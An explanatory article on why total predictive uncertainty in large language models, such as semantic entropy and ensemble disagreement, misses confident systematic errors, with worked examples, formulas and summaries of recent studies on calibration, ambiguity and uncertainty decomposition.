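# Overconfident model errors that total predictive uncertainty does not reveal

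## What total predictive uncertainty measures

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from probabilities that it computes at each step, so it can give different answers to the same question. Total predictive uncertainty measures how widely those answers vary. Developers use it as a filter. If the answers agree, the system gives its answer; if they vary widely, it withholds the answer, looks something up or hands the question to a person. The filter's main appeal is that it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It works badly when a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, because the spread is then small and the filter lets the error through.

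Research groups compute several different quantities under this one name, so the definitions need some care.

### From repeated answers to one number

A model's predictive distribution for a question is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Nobody can list every sentence a model might write, so researchers estimate the distribution from a sample. They put the question to the model several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take each group's share of the sample as its probability. The total uncertainty is the entropy of those shares:

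$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

Here $c$ runs over the groups, and $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model sees a picture of two objects and has to say which is bigger. In ten samples, it answers "left" nine times and "right" once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits. Ten identical answers would give 0 bits, and an even split would give 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers.

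The grouping step is newer than the rest. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it under the name semantic entropy. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", entropy computed over strings of words stays at 0.94 nats, although the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on Paris. Entropy computed over meanings falls to 0.33 nats (0.47 bits, as in the picture example, where the two groups also hold 0.9 and 0.1). To group answers, the method uses a language model to check whether each implies the other in the context of the question.

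*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to detect false answers, sampling ten answers per question. It also tests the simple counting version described above, which ignores token probabilities and so works on models that return only text. The counting version performed about as well.

The estimate depends on the number of samples, how the answers are grouped, and possibly the sampling settings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that the estimate tends to be too low when there are few samples. For example, if a model gives one answer 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time, its true entropy is 0.29 bits, but about 60 per cent of ten-answer samples contain only the first answer and give an estimate of zero. Grouping errors can make the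 estimate too high. Farquhar and colleagues show a case where their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups and marked the model as uncertain about the launch date of a television service. The evidence on sampling settings is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature, which controls how random the draws are, can change performance significantly, while Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details.

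When a study also varies the wording of the question, it averages the predictive distributions over the wordings before taking the entropy. The order matters because if one wording always produces "left" and another always produces "right", each wording's distribution has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit.

### Small spread, large error

A question's error rate is the share of sampled answers that are wrong. In *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models*, Yang, Hao and colleagues vary how a question names the objects in a picture and average the error rate over all wordings and samples. A confident error is a wrong answer given with low total uncertainty. No natural boundary separates "low" from "high", so whoever builds the filter has to choose a threshold.

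In the nine-to-one split, the error rate is 10 per cent if the left object is bigger and 90 per cent if the right one is. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both cases, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which group is correct. For a question with two possible answers, uncertainty rises with the error rate up to 50 per cent and then falls, reaching zero for a model that is always wrong.

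| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error** | The samples agree on the right answer. The filter passes it, correctly. | The samples differ but most are valid. The filter stops good answers. |
| **High error** | The samples agree on a wrong answer. The filter passes it: a confident error. | The samples scatter and many are wrong. The filter stops them, correctly. |

A question can fall in the top right cell when it has several valid answers. This is almost impossible with a single right answer, unless the grouping step has split one meaning in two. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of naming one component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that names each about a third of the time is never wrong, yet its uncertainty is nearly 1.6 bits.

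A filter on total uncertainty misses the errors in the bottom left cell, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. They built it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically, and they write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

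"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" argues that confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, were a principal category of error in practice. Its evidence is that semantic entropy outperformed a detector trained on labelled examples, which could in principle spot repeated errors too. The inference is reasonable for the models tested, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, but it doesn't settle what share of a newer model's errors are arbitrary.

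### Aleatoric and epistemic parts

Statisticians have long separated two reasons for being unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, as when a question has several valid answers or a measurement is noisy, and more training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and better data or a better model could reduce it. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the split:

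$$H[y \mid x, D] = \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[H[y \mid x, w]\big] + I[y; w \mid x, D]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $D$ is the training data, and $w$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on the same data could have produced many different settings of $w$, and $p(w \mid D)$ is how plausible each setting is given that data. The left side is the entropy of the answers after averaging over all these possible models. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ on the right averages the entropy within each model, which is the aleatoric part. The mutual information $I$, the epistemic part, measures how much we would learn from an answer about which model produced it. It is large only where plausible models disagree.

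Two equally plausible models illustrate the formula. If each outputs "left" half the time and "right" half the time, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one always outputs "left" and the other always outputs "right", the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. If both always output "left", every term is zero, even when the bigger object is on the right and both models are wrong.

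Anyone who samples a single finished model has only one $w$, so the mutual information drops out and leaves $H[y \mid x, w]$, the term labeled aleatoric in the formula. Yang and colleagues call this quantity total uncertainty and split it further by factors such as wording. The aleatoric label fits it poorly. When a model gives varying answers to a question that has one right answer, the cause is more likely a gap in what it learned, which is epistemic in the plain sense.

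Researchers disagree even about what "epistemic" means. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply these terms to agents built on language models, considers a case where only two candidate models remain, each assigning probability 1 to a different outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models are left.

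### Three quantities called total uncertainty

In the sense used so far, total uncertainty is the entropy of one model's own answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, give the name to something else, the spread of one model's answers plus their disagreement with the answers of other models. The sum simplifies to one minus the average similarity between this model's answers and theirs. Tomov and colleagues use the name for a third quantity, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of answers $p^{*}$ and the model's distribution $p$:

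$$\mathrm{CE}(p^{*}, p) = H(p^{*}) + \mathrm{KL}(p^{*} \,\|\, p)$$

In their scheme, the aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, $H(p^{*})$. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. When a question has one right answer, $H(p^{*})$ is zero and the sum of the two parts is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer.

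The nine-to-one model shows how much the three can differ. Here, two answers have similarity 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Quantity | What it requires | Wrong nine times in ten | Right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one model's answers | Samples from that model | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Own spread plus disagreement (Hamidieh and colleagues) | Samples from other models too | 0.90 if the others are always right, 0.18 if they make the same error equally often | 0.10 if the others are always right |
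| Cross-entropy (Tomov and colleagues) | The true distribution of answers | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |

A confident error scores low on the entropy of the model's own answers. It can score high when the measure also includes other models' predictions, provided those models do not share the error. It always scores high on cross-entropy, because the model has left little probability for anything correct. But computing cross-entropy requires knowing the correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate a filter in an experiment but not as a filter in practice. A claim that total uncertainty catches confident errors may be true of one of these quantities and false of another. From here on, "total uncertainty" means the entropy of one model's predictive distribution.

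### Calibration and discrimination

Two separate properties make a confidence score useful. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to rank wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use an example to show that a model can have the first without the second. A model that gives every answer 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors.

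The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Say a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6 confidence, of which 24 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15 in the first bin and equals it in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. Entropy cannot be used directly as the confidence in this formula because it is not a probability. A common substitute is the share of the most frequent answer, which is 0.9 when nine of ten answers agree.

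The choice of bins affects ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), an early application of ECE to neural networks, used bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) object that authors rarely justify such choices. Their larger complaint is that calibration figures were missing from the public reports for all nine recent model releases they reviewed, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

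The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence, or equivalently the lower uncertainty. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking. For example, three right answers might have uncertainties of 0, 0.72 and 0.88 bits, and two wrong ones 0.47 and 0.97 bits. The wrong answer at 0.97 is more uncertain than all three right ones, but the wrong answer at 0.47 is more uncertain than only one. Four of the six pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.67. Without the more confident error, the one at 0.47 bits, it would be 1.

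A score can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Know When You're Wrong* reports this pattern in several model families, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had a high ECE. Yang and colleagues use "calibration" for the correlation between an uncertainty score and the error rate across questions, which is closer to discrimination as the term is used here.

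A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system withholds its most uncertain answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. For the same five answers, the risk at full coverage is 40 per cent. Withholding the most uncertain answer lowers it to 25 per cent. Withholding the next raises it to 33 per cent, and the one after that to 50 per cent, because both of those answers are right and the error at 0.47 bits remains. Tightening the threshold therefore does not reliably reduce risk when an error has lower uncertainty than most of the right answers.

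In practice, uncertainty scores fall well short of a perfect ranking. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over word strings. In the literature that Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, using a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 to cut the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28 per cent.

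### Sampled uncertainty and confidence in words

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. A reply such as "I am 80% sure" is also generated text, and it may not match the spread of answers that repeated sampling would show. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish token probabilities, confidence stated in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing, and they warn that a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another.

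Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared two of these signals in three mid-sized open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The first was the model's stated confidence, averaged over the samples that reached the majority answer, and the second was the share of samples that gave that answer. On mathematical tasks with eight samples per question, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.814 and agreement reached 0.794. A plain average of the two reached 0.842 with only two samples. Averaging would gain little if both signals carried the same information, so each evidently detects some errors that the other does not.

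Yona and colleagues propose that a model's stated confidence should match the consistency of its answers. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. This seems a sensible aim, and easier to reach than having the model identify all its own mistakes, because it depends only on the model's internal state. But it does not prevent confident errors, since a model that repeats one wrong answer would correctly report that it is confident. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and think that only adding to the model's knowledge can remove them.

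## What theory says about low uncertainty and high error

A filter on total uncertainty misses a larger share of a model's errors when more of those errors are confident. For questions with two possible answers, simple algebra gives the full relationship between uncertainty and error.

### Two possible answers

The derivation below needs only the definitions of entropy and error rate, and none of the cited papers is its source. Let $e$ be the error rate on one question. If only two answers are possible, the right one has the remaining share, $1-e$, and the entropy is a function of the error rate:

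$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

The formula gives the same value for $e$ and $1-e$, so error rates of 5 and 95 per cent both give 0.29 bits. Drawing more samples doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it only makes the estimate of that shared value more precise.

Entropy rises with the error rate as long as the error rate is below one half. If a model is wrong less than half the time on every question, ranking the questions by uncertainty also ranks them perfectly by error rate. A few questions with error rates above one half are enough to make the ranking wrong. Suppose a model is wrong half the time on 20 of 100 questions, and either 5 per cent or 95 per cent of the time on each of the other 80.

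| Questions at 5% error | Questions at 50% | Questions at 95% | Overall error rate | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 14% | 1.00 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 23% | 0.45 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 32% | 0.25 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 68% | −0.25 |

When a model is systematically wrong on ten questions in a hundred, the correlation between total uncertainty and error falls by more than half. Overall accuracy alone does not explain the drop. A model with an error rate of 5 per cent on 60 questions and 50 per cent on 40 also has an overall error rate of 23 per cent, yet its correlation is 1, because all its errors come from wavering between answers. Total uncertainty therefore tracks error when a model is mostly right, but becomes a poor guide to it when the model is often systematically wrong.

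With more than two possible answers, wrong answers can differ from one another, which weakens the symmetry between low and high error rates. For $K$ possible answers and an error rate $e$, the entropy lies between $H(e)$, when all the wrong samples agree, and $H(e)+e\log_2(K-1)$, when they spread evenly over the wrong options. With ten options, an error rate of 5 per cent allows 0.29 to 0.44 bits, while 95 per cent allows 0.29 to 3.30. A filter therefore has a better chance of catching errors on open questions than on two-way choices. But the minimum is still $H(e)$, as it is with two options, and a model that has learned one particular falsehood ends up there.

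*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) evaluates semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because they share a misconception. With five completions per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. The difference is in the expected direction but small relative to the variation within each group, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The fairly conservative sampling settings may explain part of this weak result, because they make all answers less varied. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92, so the activations apparently contained information about correctness that did not show up as variation in the models' answers.

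### One right answer among many

Tomov and colleagues prove two results for questions that have exactly one right answer. On such questions, the epistemic error is the model's loss, $-\ln p(y^{*})$ in nats, where $y^{*}$ is the right answer. This error is 0.05 if the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.95, and 3.0 if it assigns 0.05.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns high entropy:

$$H(p)\ge\delta \;\Rightarrow\; -\ln p(y^{*})\ge-\ln\alpha_\delta$$

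Here $\delta$ is an entropy threshold, and $\alpha_\delta$ is the largest probability that any single answer can have when the entropy is at least $\delta$. When the distribution is widely spread, no answer can dominate, including the right one. With ten possible answers and an entropy of 2 bits, no answer can have more than 66 per cent of the probability, so at least 34 per cent of the samples must be wrong. At 3 bits, at least 65 per cent must be wrong. This bound holds for each individual question, and it can be applied without knowing the right answer.

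Low entropy comes with no such guarantee for the individual question. Theorem 3.2 gives only a probability, taken over all the questions on which the model is confident:

$$\Pr\big(-\ln p(y^{*})\le-\ln\gamma_\delta \,\big|\, H(p)\le\delta\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma_\delta)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}$$

Let $\gamma_\delta$ be the smallest probability that the leading answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$. If the leading answer is right, the loss is at most $-\ln\gamma_\delta$, which is small. If it is wrong, the right answer has probability at most $1-\gamma_\delta$, so the loss is at least $-\ln(1-\gamma_\delta)$, which is large. Many of these confident errors would raise $\bar L$, the average loss over all questions, confident or not, so a low $\bar L$ limits how many there can be.

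A prediction with total uncertainty of at most 0.29 bits gives its leading answer at least 95 per cent of the probability, so each error at this confidence has a loss of at least $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0 nats. If 70 per cent of the model's predictions are this confident, the share of them that are wrong is at most the model's average loss divided by 3.0 × 0.7, or about 2.1. An average loss of 0.2 therefore guarantees that at least about 90 per cent of the confident predictions are right. With an average loss of 1.0, the guarantee falls to about 52 per cent, and above about 2.1 there is no guarantee.

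The theorem explains why semantic entropy did well on ordinary trivia, but it is less reassuring for someone running a filter. The average loss can be computed only on questions with known answers, so inferring "probably right" from "low entropy" already relies on labelled data from the same kind of questions. A low average loss can also hide a subject on which the model is consistently wrong. Suppose one subject makes up 5 per cent of the questions, and the model always gives 95 per cent of the probability to a wrong answer there. That subject adds 0.15 nats to the average loss. If the model gives the right answer 97 per cent on everything else, its average loss is about 0.18, below the 0.2 in the example. The 90 per cent guarantee still holds for the whole set, even though every confident prediction in that subject is wrong.

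Calibration gives a tidier link between entropy and loss, at the price of a stronger assumption. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, consider a model whose next-token probabilities are fully calibrated. For such a model, average entropy equals average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q_X(Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[H(q_X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the context, $Y$ is the token that follows, and $q_X$ is the model's prediction. If the model is calibrated, low entropy means low loss on average, and confident errors can occur only as often as the predicted probabilities imply. A systematic excess of such errors would be a calibration failure by definition.

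Real models come close to this condition in some settings. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 checkpoints from four open model families, and the loss on fresh text fell by less than 0.34 per cent. But that test measured next-token prediction on running text. Whole answers sampled from a chat model follow a different distribution, which later training may have changed substantially.

Tomov and colleagues found that in the versions of models trained to follow instructions, entropy fell to zero on most of their ambiguous questions, even though these have several valid answers. For single-answer questions, they used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and measured a concordance score. This is the chance that, of two questions with different epistemic errors, the one with the larger error also gets the higher uncertainty. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for a random ranking. For semantic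 entropy, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 between the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 14B. They attribute the drop to models always giving the same answer, which leaves no differences in uncertainty to rank. However, the score rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the explanation fits two of the three pairs.

### Several right answers

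If a question has several valid answers, even the guarantee for high entropy no longer holds. The epistemic error is then the full Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $p^{*}$ and the model's distribution $p$. Tomov and colleagues show in Proposition 3.3 that no function of $p$ alone can recover this error. For any $p$ over $K$ answers, the error is zero if $p^{*} = p$, but some other $p^{*}$ makes it at least $\ln K$.

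The same prediction can have a different error depending on the true distribution. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the true distribution is the same, the error is zero. If the third answer is the only right one, the error is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.3 nats. The prediction's entropy is the same in both cases, as is any other score computed from those three probabilities.

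The second of these truths is a question with one right answer, so confident errors can occur at low entropy even without ambiguity. A distribution concentrated on one answer is compatible with both a right and a wrong prediction, and only the average loss makes one more likely than the other. Ambiguity adds a problem at high entropy, which may then reflect a model that knows all the valid answers.

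Mutual information in an ensemble of models, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, has the same problem. When a question has one right answer, large mutual information still implies a large error, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, to which Theorem 3.1 applies. Proposition 3.4 shows that this implication fails when there are several right answers. For example, suppose three models are asked to name one component of the fire triangle, and the first is certain of heat, the second of fuel and the third of oxygen. Their disagreement is as large as possible, but if the three answers are equally common in the true distribution, the average of the models matches it exactly and the epistemic error is zero.

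Testing this required questions with known answer distributions, so Tomov and colleagues built two sets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. They estimated each distribution by counting the English Wikipedia passages that supported each valid answer. A passage had to contain both the answer and a keyword from the question, and a language model checked whether it stated the fact. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives a "true" distribution of 0.67 and 0.33. They then drew 30 answers per question from each of six models, the base and instruction-trained versions of the three already named, and scored several methods by concordance.

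| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Classifiers and regressions on internal activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The paper describes the results on ambiguous questions as near-random. That description is accurate for the ensemble on MAQA\* but slightly overstated for semantic entropy on AmbigQA\*, where many questions have a nearly one-sided answer distribution. Performance got worse as the true distribution became more even, and on the most ambiguous questions several scores ranked the errors backwards. Larger models did not fix this problem. Semantic entropy improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*.

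The weak point of this experiment is that it can assign a high error to a model whose answers are all correct. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always correct, but its distribution is far from 0.67 for "Elsa" and 0.33 for "Anna". If "Anna" gets the 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues assign to answers that never appear in the samples, the model's epistemic error is about 0.89 nats. A model that gives each name half the time has an error of only 0.06. Instruction-trained models have collapsed entropy, so they produce many cases of "low uncertainty, high error" in which every answer is correct. There is also no proof that a perfect model's distribution would match passage counts in Wikipedia. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, which supports the counting method more than the assumption that a perfect model would match the counts.

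A test that accepts any valid answer as correct avoids this difficulty. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 pairs of related questions, one with a single right answer and one with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They measured how well each uncertainty score could be used to choose which answers to withhold, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several valid answers. All sixteen methods scored lower on the second kind, and confidence stated in words fell most, from 0.611 to 0.262. For catching false answers, semantic entropy is therefore roughly a quarter less effective when a question has several valid answers, though still much better than random choice.

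Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) reach a similar position by a different approach in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They found that error rates rose clearly with uncertainty on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They then trained small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, with and without an estimate of how ambiguous the question was. For Qwen3-14B and semantic entropy, adding the estimate raised the error-prediction score from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, on the same scale from random to perfect. They chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The improvement on TriviaQA is surprising because researchers usually assume each of its questions has one right answer, though the paper cites an estimate that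 about 16 per cent are ambiguous.

The team that built the original MAQA questions found, to the contrary, that entropy and answer consistency still worked well on questions with several valid answers. The two findings may be compatible. The MAQA team asked models to list all the valid answers, and a model that knows the complete list can give it every time. When the same model is asked for only one of those answers, its knowledge of several shows up as variation between its responses.

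### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

An ensemble has a blind spot even on questions without any ambiguity. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, locate it in the old statistical distinction between bias and variance. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, on fresh data and with fresh random seeds. Its expected loss is a sum:

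$$\text{expected loss}=\underbrace{H(p^{*})}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{D(p^{*},\bar p)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the prediction of one trained model, $\bar p$ is a suitable average over all of them, and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. Disagreement among models can reveal only the variance, not the bias, which is the distance between the average model and the truth.

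Jiménez and colleagues' main example is a curve with one input, which wiggles rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble of small neural networks flattened the wiggles. The networks made similar predictions, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low in the same region where those predictions were clearly wrong. Their error was also counted as noise, which raised the aleatoric estimate. In that experiment, the error therefore did raise total uncertainty, but as aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. When a language model assigns 95 per cent probability to a wrong answer, the total does not reflect the error in this way, because the distribution of the model's answers is its only estimate of noise. Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound.

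Ravanbakhsh and colleagues express the same gap in units of loss. They take the average loss of the ensemble's members, subtract the part that no model could avoid, and split the rest into two parts. The "visible" part is the reduction in loss from pooling the members' predictions, and the "invisible" part is the avoidable loss that remains after pooling. For example, suppose an ensemble of two members faces a question with two possible answers. If one member gives the right answer a probability of 95 per cent and the other gives it 5 per cent, the pooled probability is 50 per cent, and the average loss of 1.52 nats splits into 0.83 visible and 0.69 invisible. If both members give the right answer 5 per cent, pooling changes nothing, so the visible part is zero and all 3.0 nats are invisible.

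### Splitting total uncertainty into components

A user with a single model can still build something like an ensemble by asking the same question in different ways. Yang and colleagues use this to divide total uncertainty by cause. Suppose a question about a picture can name its objects by different attributes $a$ (colour, shape, position) and can have different wordings $r$. The chain rule for entropy gives

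$$\underbrace{H[y\mid x,w]}_{U_t}=\underbrace{I[y;a\mid x,w]}_{U_a}+\underbrace{I[y;r\mid a,x,w]}_{U_r}+\underbrace{H[y\mid a,r,x,w]}_{U_o}$$

The total $U_t$ is the entropy after averaging over all the attributes and wordings. The attribute component $U_a$ measures how much the answers depend on which attribute names the objects. The wording component $U_r$ measures how much they depend on the wording once the attribute is fixed. The residual uncertainty $U_o$ is the spread of the answers when the user repeats exactly the same prompt. The rule extends to any number of factors, provided that varying them does not change the right answer, since a factor that changes it is part of the question.

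Each component is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the attributes, it measures how far the answers under one attribute lie from the answers averaged over all of them:

$$U_a=\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid a,x,w)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,w)\big)\big]$$

The order of the split can change the size of each component. Suppose there are two attributes and two wordings, and the model answers "left" when the first attribute is paired with the first wording or the second with the second, and "right" otherwise. Knowing the attribute alone reveals nothing about the answer, so $U_a$ is zero and the wording component is the full 1 bit. Splitting by wording first reverses the result. Yang and colleagues recommend splitting in the order the prompt is put together, so that each factor comes after any factor its choice depends on. That is sensible, but a large component still doesn't prove that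 its factor acts alone.

Kullback–Leibler divergences and the residual entropy are never negative, so no component can be larger than the total. If the total is 0.29 bits, every component is at most 0.29 bits, and if the total is zero, every component is zero. The components therefore cannot reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer under every attribute and every wording, just as an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

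The other fact explains how a component can nevertheless do better than the total across a set of questions. Because the total is a sum, its covariance with the error rate $E$ is the sum of the components' covariances. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$\rho(U_t,E)=\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_t}\,\rho(U_i,E)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across questions, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$, and $\sigma_t$ is that of the total. The weights are positive, so correlations of opposite sign work against each other. Take two components that vary equally and independently. If their correlations with error are 0.6 and −0.3, the total has a correlation of only 0.21, and with 0.5 and −0.5 it has none. A useful component can also drown without any opposition, if it varies much less from question to question than the others do.

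A negative correlation means that the model errs more on the questions where its answers vary less. On the two-answer curve, this can happen when the model is wrong more than half the time, because a further rise in the error rate makes its answers more uniform. Yang and colleagues suggest that averaging over prompts may also cause it by reinforcing a model's existing biases. They measured components of opposite sign in both of their experiments.

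Three small cases show what the split can and cannot do. Each has two possible answers and two wordings, with the attribute held fixed.

| Model's behaviour | Error rate | Total | Wording component | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 95% of the time under both wordings | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0.29 bits |
| Always right under one wording, always wrong under the other | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
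| Even split under both wordings | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The model that changes its answer with the wording and the model that guesses have the same total uncertainty, and only the components distinguish them. This distinction is useful if, on a given task, one of these behaviours goes with error more often than the other. Splitting the total does not help identify the systematically wrong model, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time under both wordings would have the same total, wording component and residual. Telling those two apart takes information from outside the model's own answers, such as questions with known answers or the answers of other models.

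## Experiments on objects named by different attributes

Yang and colleagues tested their split of total uncertainty on the question of which of two objects in a picture is bigger. A prompt can name the same object by its colour, shape or position ("the green object", "the square" or "the object on the left"), and they wanted to know whether a model's answer changes with the name. They call this choice of name "attribution". To answer consistently under every name, a model has to link each attribute to the right object, which is called attribute binding.

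The experiment comes from a paper in the programme of *Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models*, a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR (2025) describes the workshop as non-archival, meaning researchers discuss their findings there without formally publishing them.

### Two objects and 360 answers

The pictures come from ManiSkill, a simulator for robot-arm tasks. Yang and colleagues removed the arm and placed two objects of different sizes on the table. They used every combination of colour (nine options), shape, size, background and camera position, which gave over 1,000 images.

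Every image came with the question "Which object is bigger?" OpenAI's GPT-4o generated six ways of naming the objects and six rephrasings of the question, making 36 prompts per image. For example, a prompt could be "Is the green object bigger than the blue one?" or "Is the circle smaller than the square?" Two open vision-language models, InternVL2-4B and Llava-1.6-7B, answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1, giving 360 answers per image from each model. GPT-4o sorted these answers into two groups, one for each object, and judged them against the correct answer.

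The split into components works as before. The ten repeats of each prompt give the residual uncertainty, the six wordings for each attribute give the wording component, and the six attributes give the attribute component.

Suppose a model always picks the wrong object when the prompt names the objects by position, and always picks the right one when it names them by any of the other five attributes. A user who names the objects only by position gets ten identical wrong answers and an entropy of zero. Using all six attributes exposes this confident error, giving an error rate of 17 per cent and an attribute component of 0.65 bits.

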